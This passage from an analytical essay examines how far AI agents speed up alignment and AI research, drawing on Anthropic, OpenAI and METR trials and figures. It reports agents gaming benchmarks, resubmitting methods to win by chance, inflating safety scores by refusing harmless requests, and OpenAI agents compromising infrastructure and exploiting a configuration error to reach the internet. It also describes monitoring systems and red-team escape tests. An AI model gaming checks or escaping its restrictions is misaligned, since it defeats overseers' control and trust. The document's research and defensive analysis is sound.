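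Each fault had three to five public benchmarks. A method's score on a benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is lower when progress is uneven. For example, scores of 80%, 80% and 5% have a geometric mean of 32% but an ordinary average of 55%. Methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities didn't count.

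The table shows each team's best valid result from the August version, which Anthropic released under the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Fault | Gap closed | Methods proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | 96% | 44 |
| Deception | 82% | 163 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) | 79% | 151 |
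| Jailbreaks | 67% | 152 |
| Social bias | 60% | 170 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 209 |
| Power seeking | 41% | 162 |
| Hallucination | 40% | 200 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 188 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | 221 |

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. They could spend up to eight hours on each method and use AI to search for papers and write up the proposal. Chen and colleagues implemented the methods and trained a model three times with each. The researchers never saw any results and couldn't revise their proposals.

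The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the human idea, or 8.6 hours on the four faults where a valid human idea scored above zero. These times exclude the literature survey.

If the hours are clock time for a team of five agents, the agents worked about 32 hours per fault to beat the best human idea. The researchers had up to 34 hours per fault, spread over about four ideas. So the agents again needed roughly as many hours of work as people did, though much of the agents' time went on training runs, which the researchers never had to wait for. The agents were much cheaper this time. Chen and colleagues put model access at $4 an hour, so 32 hours cost about $130, plus the chips for training. Thirty-four hours of human work at $150 an hour cost about $5,100.

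### The best of 150 scores

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, since only the agents, not the people, could learn from results. A team's score is also the best of about 150, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high.

Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of about 3 points. The highest score will then be about 8 points above the methods' true score. The best of four human ideas would gain less than 2 points from luck if each score is an average over three training runs.

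The bias is smaller when the methods really do differ. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ and the noise has one of σ, and both follow bell curves, the best of 150 scores is too high by about

2.6 × σ² / √(σ² + τ²).

With σ = 3 and τ = 20, this comes to only 1.2 points, because the winner's score then reflects mostly the quality of the method and very little luck. The agents' methods varied a lot, so luck probably explains little of an 82% score on deception. It could matter more for sycophancy, where the best method closed only 26% of the gap.

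A more serious problem with the headline figures is that they compare the agents' best method with the average human one. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, averaged over several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. But it also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which puts that proposal between 60% and 70%. One person's untested idea therefore achieved most of the improvement that five agents reached after 163 attempts.

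That idea and the agents' winning method for deception work in much the same way. Both train the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. The agents' version adds pairs of examples that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so that the model learns to correct false statements instead of contradicting everything. Researchers usually make this kind of refinement after seeing what goes wrong, but the people in this trial had no chance to make one.

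To check whether the gains were real, Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The top method beat the untrained model there on all ten faults. The methods the researchers selected for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These methods mostly did well in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The methods transferred much better than those in the April trial.

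However, in the audit, middling methods from the leaderboard improved the models about as much as the winners did. Deception scores fell from 7.5 for the untrained model to 5.4 with a middling method and 5.7 with the winner. Prompt injection scores fell from 8.7 to 2.5 and 2.1, respectively. The agents may have spent much of their time raising benchmark scores without making the models much safer. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of the two faults, which is too few to tell whether the gains level off.

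Results also depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. One team worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark and closed 71% of the gap on it. Of two related benchmarks the team hadn't seen, its method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 12% on the other. Somebody has to find several good benchmarks for each fault before agents can work on it. The researchers did this by hand, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for every candidate, and don't report how long it took.

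Cheating was less of a problem than in April. The agents submitted a trained model instead of answers and never saw the test questions, and another AI checked their code before each run. A later review of all 1,601 methods in the latest version of the paper found cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). In most cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Only one such attempt reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The reviewer was also a Claude model, so it may have missed some.

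The check on general abilities was fairly lenient. All ten winning methods made the models worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. These drops were within the margin of error, so the methods passed. A team would probably have to do more work before using one of them.

### What iteration adds

Comparing the agents' first attempts with their later ones could show how much it helps to try again after seeing a score, because a first attempt is about as close as these trials come to a one-shot answer from the same model.

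The data don't allow an exact comparison, because Chen and colleagues plot every method's score in order but print only the winners' scores. They also give some figures for the early part of the runs. In two further experiments, twelve agents worked for a week on ten faults at once, in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The score combines the gap closed on each fault with the number of faults improved.

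| Runs | Early score | Final score | Early as a share of final |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fault at a time, average of ten runs | After a quarter of the run | End of the run | About 80% |
| Ten faults at once, 32-billion model | 11.2 after two hours | 21.6 | 52% |
| Ten faults at once, 72-billion model | 4.2 after two hours | 38.7 | 11% |

If the agents submitted models at a steady pace, they made only three or four submissions in the first two hours of the week-long runs. Further iteration raised the score to about twice the best of these early scores on one model and to nine times the best on the other. The gain over the first submission must be at least as large. These are single runs that used a different scoring measure from the main trial, so the gain on other problems could be well outside this range.

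The crossing times also suggest that many of the agents' first attempts scored nothing. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pass the people across all seven faults and 8.6 hours across four of them, which leaves an average of about 3.5 hours for the other three. On those three, either all the human ideas scored zero or the best one had damaged the model's general abilities. Where all the human ideas scored zero, the agents only needed a valid score above zero to pass the people. An agent took at most about 1.6 hours per method, so if first attempts usually worked, the agents should have passed the people sooner.

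Most of the gain comes in the first quarter of a run, which covers roughly 38 methods and takes at most 12 hours. A person who implemented and trained one method per working day would need more than seven weeks to test as many. Forecasts as accurate as today's might remove 18% to 43% of the experiments, which would shorten the work to four to six weeks. On a problem like this, where a test takes half an hour and returns a score, a predictor can't make up for the time people spend on each round.

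But people may need fewer rounds. Assuming a steady pace over 48 hours, the agents had tried about 20 methods by the time they passed the best human idea, while the people had proposed about four untested ideas. In a week or two, a researcher who could revise an idea two or three times with a predictor's advice might do nearly as well as the agents. Nobody has tested this, and doing so would be the most useful addition to either trial.

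Some faults may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and measuring them could require many long runs, so the agents couldn't try hundreds of methods. For such cases, Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast whether a method will work before anyone runs it.

### A model stronger than the agents

In the week-long experiments, the agents often made the models safer by making them refuse more requests. On the 32-billion-parameter model, 69 of the 73 rejected submissions failed a check for whether the model refused harmless requests. The best rejected submission scored 48, more than twice the score of the best accepted one. Without the check, the agents would have appeared to make much faster progress while producing a less helpful model.

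Chen and colleagues also tried the agents on a production-grade model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

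This is more encouraging than April's result on Sonnet 4, but it is little evidence of how fast agents can replace a developer's alignment work. Sonnet 5 was optimising against the ten faults that the audit measures, while Anthropic's own training must address many others. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That figure appears to count training examples, and Anthropic doesn't say how many working hours the production procedure took to develop. It also hasn't tested whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

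Anthropic has released the code for both trials, but nobody seems to have published an independent replication of either. All the human comparisons so far come from Anthropic, which sells the agents.

### Whether people need to set the direction

The two trials appear to have conflicting results on whether agents do better with human guidance. If guidance helped, people would have to spend time choosing each project's direction.

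In April, Wen and colleagues compared nine agents that each had an assigned direction with nine that chose their own. The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which the student learns from its own predictions. They reached almost three times the human score, or a little under 0.69, while the directed agents reached 0.97. Assigning directions was a good use of the researchers' time, since nine vague suggestions can't have taken long to write.

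In August, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the ideas that people had submitted and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own ideas. Agents given a human idea had to implement it first and then improve it, though they could drop it if something else clearly worked better. The two groups did about equally well.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether giving agents different starting ideas would help, as it seemed to in April. For jailbreaks, they ran seven teams with no human idea, seven whose five agents all started from the same human idea, and seven whose agents each started from a different one. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Different starting ideas led teams to try a wider range of methods, but only for about the first 20 attempts. After that, the agents read each other's results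 and settled on one family of methods, as the other teams had.

The type of guidance may explain much of the difference. The April directions were vague and mainly kept the agents apart, while the August ideas were detailed methods that an agent had to build before it could learn whether they were any good. During development, Wen and colleagues similarly found that agents did much worse when given a large pool of specific ideas, written in advance by Claude, than when given vague directions. The agents also did worse with a fixed sequence of steps, because it stopped them from running a small test of a doubtful assumption before committing to a full run.

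The problems also differed in how well studied they were. Researchers have published many methods for correcting sycophancy or jailbreaks, and the August agents read a survey of them before they started. An agent that already knows the standard methods gains less from being told one. In a small test on sycophancy without internet access, agents with the survey closed 29% of the gap and agents without it closed 21%, although each figure comes from a single run. Training a strong model on weak labels is a more open problem, so the agents' favourite approach was less likely to be the best one.

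The April result could also be partly luck, because it compares only one team of each kind. When Chen and colleagues repeated the same set-up in their sycophancy tests, the results varied by more than the differences they wanted to measure. The August comparison has far more runs and deserves more weight for well-studied faults. For open problems, giving each agent a different vague direction still seems worth the few minutes it takes. Repeating the April comparison several times, with some teams starting from detailed human ideas, would show whether the type of guidance or the type of problem matters more.

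## What AI companies' own records show about speed

Anthropic's two trials each covered a few days of work on one kind of problem. AI companies also have several years of records on their own staff's work, which give a rough idea of what changed when AI began to run code as well as write it.

### Code per engineer

From 2023, Anthropic staff used chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied into an editor and ran themselves. In February 2025, the company released a preview of Claude Code, an agent that runs the code it writes. Anthropic counted how many lines of code each engineer added to its shared codebase per day. The number stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and climbed faster in 2026, when the models could work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

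The chatbot years resemble case B of the invented project, in which a predictor that writes code on request makes coding and debugging twice as fast. Anthropic's engineers had such help for about two years, with no visible effect on how much code they merged. Taken at face value, this record means the gain came only once the AI could run code itself.

But the models also became much more capable. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. A chatbot that can write only short snippets saves little time, but a 2026 model limited to answering questions might write a whole working program in one reply.

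Another of Anthropic's tests suggests how much difference a better model can make by itself. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Both models could run and time their code, so autonomy can't explain the difference between them. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-ups depends on how much the starting code can be improved. To isolate the effect of autonomy, a company would have to give two groups of engineers the same model and have one group run all the code by hand.

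Lines of code also overstate output, as Anthropic acknowledges. Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code in May 2026. If engineers merged eight times as much code as in 2024, the remainder, less than 20%, could still be up to 1.6 times their entire 2024 output. They probably weren't writing more by hand than before they had agents. Anthropic explains that the remainder includes automatically generated code and some of Claude's work that its system misses. The count also covers only production code, and researchers write plenty of experimental code that they never merge.

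Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Like other work that people take on only once it becomes easy, the fixes are probably worth less than four years of a person's time.

### What researchers believe about their own speed

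In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

The technical workers METR surveyed that spring gave lower figures. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median answer was that AI made it 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the wording of the question.

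Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. This may be because they do different work, but METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they knew how badly participants in its earlier trial had judged their own speed.

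That trial took place in early 2025, with 16 software developers. Their tasks took 19% longer when they used AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet they believed AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points. The tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date, but the misjudgement is still relevant. People who couldn't tell whether AI made them faster or slower may also have trouble telling a twofold gain from a fourfold one.

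By February 2026, METR thought that AI probably helped developers more than it had a year earlier. The raw results of a later trial gave some evidence of a speed-up, but METR considers them very weak evidence of its size because of how the participants were selected. For example, METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who was willing to take part. Trials like this may also become more expensive, because participants must do half the work without AI and METR expects the extra effort this takes to grow.

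METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on an earlier staff survey. METR considered the survey weak evidence of the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. The March poll had a much larger sample, but that doesn't correct for bias if most respondents err in the same direction. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the gains with less bias than the researchers.

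### From individual output to overall progress

Even if researchers produce four times as much, the company's models may not improve four times as fast. In August 2026, Anthropic estimated in its risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The most thorough outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. These staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but got free use of its models.

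METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table compares this with the other estimates.

| Measure | Increase | Compared with | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code per Anthropic engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2024 | Company's count |
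| Output of Anthropic's researchers, March 2026 | About 4 times | Working without AI | Self-report |
| Productivity with Anthropic's best internal model, autumn 2026 | About 12 times | Working without AI | Self-report |
| Speed of technical workers, early 2026 | 3 times | Working without AI | Self-report |
| Value of technical workers' output, early 2026 | 1.4–2 times | Working without AI | Self-report |
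| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 times | Growth before October 2025 | METR's analysis of company data |

The figure of 12 times comes from informal polls and interviews, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half as much. The 12 isn't directly comparable with the 1.9, because Anthropic's staff already used some AI before October 2025. They also hadn't used the newest model for long, so much of their work with it may not have affected benchmark scores yet.

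Even so, a company can have much faster researchers without proportionally faster progress. By Amdahl's law, making 55% of the work 12 times faster would double the overall speed. The other 45% could include waiting for training runs, deciding what to do next and checking results. This is only one way to reconcile the two figures. The simplest alternative is that staff overestimate their productivity.

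The benchmark estimate is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8 times, and the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable choices of analysis. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4 times. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. At 80%, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That would fit Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled its speed. It would also fit the estimate of at least 1.5 times that thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* attributes to the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. METR is confident that Anthropic didn't get the acceleration by scaling up training computing power more quickly.

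Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say exactly how much.

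METR found that the gains came mostly from people using AI as a research assistant while staying in control, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The best-documented speed-up so far therefore comes from assistants that do much more than a question-answering predictor, because they write and run code, but don't carry out the whole research cycle alone as an autonomous agent would.

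### How much people still do

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where the AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

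According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was fully autonomous. Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks sampled from its internal records for July, which it sorted into 378 categories. One instance of Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and another assigned the level. The results therefore depend on Claude's judgement of its own role, and partly on what staff happened to write down.

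A level doesn't measure speed. If the 26% were a share of working hours and people no longer spent any time on it, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of the benefit so far must come from the much larger share of work that people and Claude do together, or from work there was no time for before.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had done fewer days of work than people.

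The 3.1 figure measures how long agents run, so it is weak evidence of how much they achieve. In Anthropic's April trial, an agent made a bit less than half as much progress per hour as a researcher. If the same were true at OpenAI, its agents would add about 1.4 days of human work for each day that people work. But the trial's ratio comes from one problem and an older model, and could easily be wrong for OpenAI's work.

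OpenAI used an automatic classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a single sentence or an hour of debugging, and OpenAI doesn't report how long they took. Even a short one can delay a project for hours if the agent gets stuck at night and nobody is there to help until morning.

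Anthropic's figures look better. In May 2026, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems, up from 26% six months earlier. The two companies' figures are hard to compare, because Anthropic sorted its tasks by how open-ended they were and OpenAI by length. Both also relied on an AI to decide what counted as a success. A person still has to check whether the agent has gone wrong, which takes time even when no correction is needed.

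Very little of what OpenAI's agents write is high-level planning. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so agents alone don't explain the record. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, as Amdahl's law would predict.

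Agents save researchers some time that counts of code or experiments don't include. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. A researcher who gets immediate help from an agent doesn't have to wait for the next session, and the people who used to help can do other work. A predictor could give much of the same help if it understood the company's systems, though the researcher would have to describe the problem and try each suggestion by hand.

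AI can also take over some of the checking that has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the code. Anthropic tested it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which the company's engineers had missed. Website code is easier to judge than an alignment result, though, because bugs in the code eventually make the website fail.

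Watching agents for dangerous behaviour takes few human hours. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. Even at an hour each, those 50 would take one person little more than a working week. But a research result can be wrong without being dangerous, so people still have to check the research separately.

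### Time lost when companies stop their agents

Research agents can also lose time because a company decides they aren't safe to run. OpenAI stopped some of its agents twice in the summer and autumn of 2026.

The first stoppage followed the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down a service it used for training. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the company barred its frontier models from any work in research clusters that could involve running code or using tools with internet access. It later assessed these workloads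 one by one before letting them resume. The new security standards took substantial engineering work and significantly delayed frontier research.

In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and inference with tool use, "defined broadly", for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). To test its defences, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits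 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI no longer allows internet access during frontier training.

The two pauses add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year. If the five researchers in the invented example couldn't use their agents for that long, they would finish an average of 149 projects a month instead of 160. People with the predictor in case C finish about 30 a month, so they would finish as many as the five researchers only if the agents were unavailable for more than four fifths of the year.

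This simple count leaves out some delays after the first pause ended, when OpenAI was still moving workloads to safer environments. It also leaves out how hard it may be for people to take over from the agents. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months, and someone in that position would probably work slowly at first if the agents stopped.

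But researchers also switched to other work. On 7 August, OpenAI further restricted its Astra model because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the number used for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. The number of experiments per experimenter also reached its record in August. An alignment team might therefore lose hardly any time if it can study its question in an older model, but a team that needs the newest model has to wait.

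The extra monitoring also takes computing power for as long as it continues. OpenAI estimates that it adds 20% to what the monitored models use. The hypothetical team with 100 chips had enough left for four large experiments a month after running its coding agents. Monitoring those agents would reduce the number to 3.6.

The first stoppage probably wouldn't have affected a predictor without tools, because it neither runs code nor uses the internet. It is less clear whether the September pause would have. The description of that pause mentions only tool use, but when OpenAI announced the restart, it said it had resumed "internal inference of our frontier models". If it had stopped all internal inference, researchers couldn't have queried a predictor based on those models either. The August restrictions on Astra applied because of what the model might be able to do, so a predictor with similar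 knowledge of hacking might also have had to move to a more secure environment.

Even if people could still query the predictor during a stoppage, they would get only part of its benefit. They could plan experiments, analyse old results and write code by hand, but experiments that required training a frontier model or letting it use tools would have to wait. The predictor would still be an advantage for conceptual work or experiments on small models, though agents based on older models could do some of that work too.

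### How much of this applies to alignment

Almost all these figures describe AI research in general. Neither Anthropic's poll nor its automation index gives a separate result for alignment, and OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. METR's estimate of progress concerns capabilities on well-specified tasks, where agents also do best. Alignment researchers working on vaguer problems could easily gain less.

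Anthropic reported that in a sample week in July 2026, safety work accounted for about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research and development, but about 12% of its AI-driven research and development. Agents may therefore be somewhat more common in safety research than in the rest of the company's work. Alternatively, other teams may use most of their chips for large training runs, which would lower safety's share of the total even if all teams relied on agents equally. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so neither percentage shows how much effort goes into safety research.

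OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to secured environments first, so this work may have lost less time than other research during the summer. Better evidence should be fairly easy to get, because Anthropic has already sorted its 15,000 tasks into categories. It could rate the alignment tasks separately and report how many human hours they still take.

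## Research without an automatic score: case studies and arguments

The number of human hours needed probably depends most on whether a computer can score the result. Chen and colleagues relied on public benchmarks in their trial, and they warn that the agents' success may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

### Why some questions have no score

Suppose researchers want a method for getting a model to report what it knows about whether a program contains a back door. They can score its answers on programs they already understand, but they want to use the method on programs that nobody understands, where they have no correct answers to compare against. On the programs they can score, a model that has learned to report whatever a human reviewer would conclude does as well as one that reports what it knows. A higher score wouldn't show which of the two the training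 has produced, so someone has to work that out another way.

Safety arguments are even harder to score. Before releasing a model, a developer has to combine tests, audits and interpretability results into an estimate of how likely the model is to be scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, call this an overall safety assessment. The only direct way to score it would be to release the model and see whether it does serious harm. Researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as answers to honesty tests, and have to judge how relevant these are to the model's behaviour after release. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, suggests that alignment may have few tasks where researchers can learn safely from real outcomes.

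Some results are easy to check without an automatic score. For example, people can see whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't write down the criteria. The hard cases are those where experts disagree or tend to make the same mistake.

On such questions, people have to frame the problem and judge the answer, whichever kind of AI they use. The number of results that stand equals the number produced times the share q that survives checking, including any later checks. If people spend f hours framing a question and c hours judging each attempt by an agent, then

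human hours per result that stands = (f + c) / q

if every attempt needs a new question, or f + c/q if agents can keep trying the same one. With 30 hours of framing, 20 hours of judging and one attempt in four surviving, this comes to 200 or 110 hours. The work that agents do for free no longer matters much.

### Agents on two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of a paper that wasn't yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote that paper to review what the agents wrote. The agents couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

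One question was whether researchers can describe a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, as a position in a space of traits and control it by changing the model's weights. This matters for alignment because a persona can affect how readily a model cheats. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers.

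Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model access, chips for experiments and unrestricted web access. It could get reviews from a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, and from outside AI reviewing tools. People fixed a software bug, extended the original deadline by a day and asked for more readable drafts, but did not otherwise intervene.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and supplied code to reproduce their results. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

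The reviewers still rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It chose five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", trained the model on text typical of each, and measured success mainly by counting words associated with the trait. The reviewer, David Africa, called this measure weak and potentially circular, because training on such text could make those words more frequent without giving any real control.

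The agent working on the detector tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that a model's internals contain no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Neither agent spent even half of its budget for model access. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again.

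By the accounting above, the agents produced two papers and neither survived, though the reviewers found some minor results interesting. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because people had to write the questions, help set the budgets and spend days on the reviews.

Trying again might not have helped much. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. This agent used more realistic data but again made no novel contribution. It spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

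There were only five runs, including two pilots. An agent that succeeded half the time would fail on both papers one time in four, so the trial can't establish a failure rate. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Each agent had to submit a paper, so one that found nothing couldn't simply report that. Newer models might do better, especially Claude Opus 5.5, which has since outperformed experts at choosing experiments.

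### Where human direction helped

In a later experiment, *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could improve such work by giving agents more direction. They had an agent based on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 create benchmarks for testing other research agents. A low score can mean that a benchmark is hard, but it can also mean that the tasks are broken or impossible, so an AI judge checked each version for faults, such as answers leaking into files that the tested models could read.

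In each run, the agent wrote ten tasks and revised them over ten rounds, keeping the hardest version that passed the judge's checks. Depending on the run, people gave it no direction, a one-sentence goal, or a detailed plan with a selection of sources. The table shows three models' scores on the final benchmarks, where lower is better. The two benchmarks made with human direction test whether a model can tell if authors have answered a reviewer's criticism.

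| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent chose the topic) | 90 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed plan and sources | 43.5 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

The detailed plan made a large difference, while the single sentence had little effect except against Opus 5. On another benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, the detailed plan lowered Opus 5's score only from 90.7 to 84.4.

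People could also help after a run had started. An agent building a benchmark of hidden bugs in training code had stalled by round five, with Muse Spark still scoring above 92. Li and colleagues then split the run in two and gave one branch three instructions: set a task that takes several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and test how the repaired code behaves. Muse Spark's final score was 64.2 on that branch's benchmark and 88.1 on the other's.

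In Anthropic's August trial, by contrast, starting from people's detailed ideas made no clear difference. People in that trial suggested methods, and a score already defined success. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people helped define success, which may be more valuable when no score exists.

However, the agent ran without direction only once, on a topic it chose itself, so the topic may explain some of the difference. The detailed plan always came with selected sources, so it is unclear which helped more. The AI judge was also the same model as the agent. Li and colleagues measured how difficult the benchmarks were, but not how many hours people spent directing the agent. Thinking of the right three instructions may take much longer than the minutes needed to write them.

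### Is formalising the question the bottleneck?

Africa, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, had predicted much of this before he reviewed the paper on personas. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), he argues that alignment research is mainly limited by formalisation (turning a vague concern into a precise question) and by deciding which directions matter.

Africa assumes that AI takes over a task sooner if the task is well specified and its output is easy to verify. In March 2026, he expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months, and the engineering in Kirgis and colleagues' trial is consistent with that forecast. But tasks can become easier to verify, and he notes that a tool for quickly deriving testable predictions from a formalisation would make this work much easier to automate.

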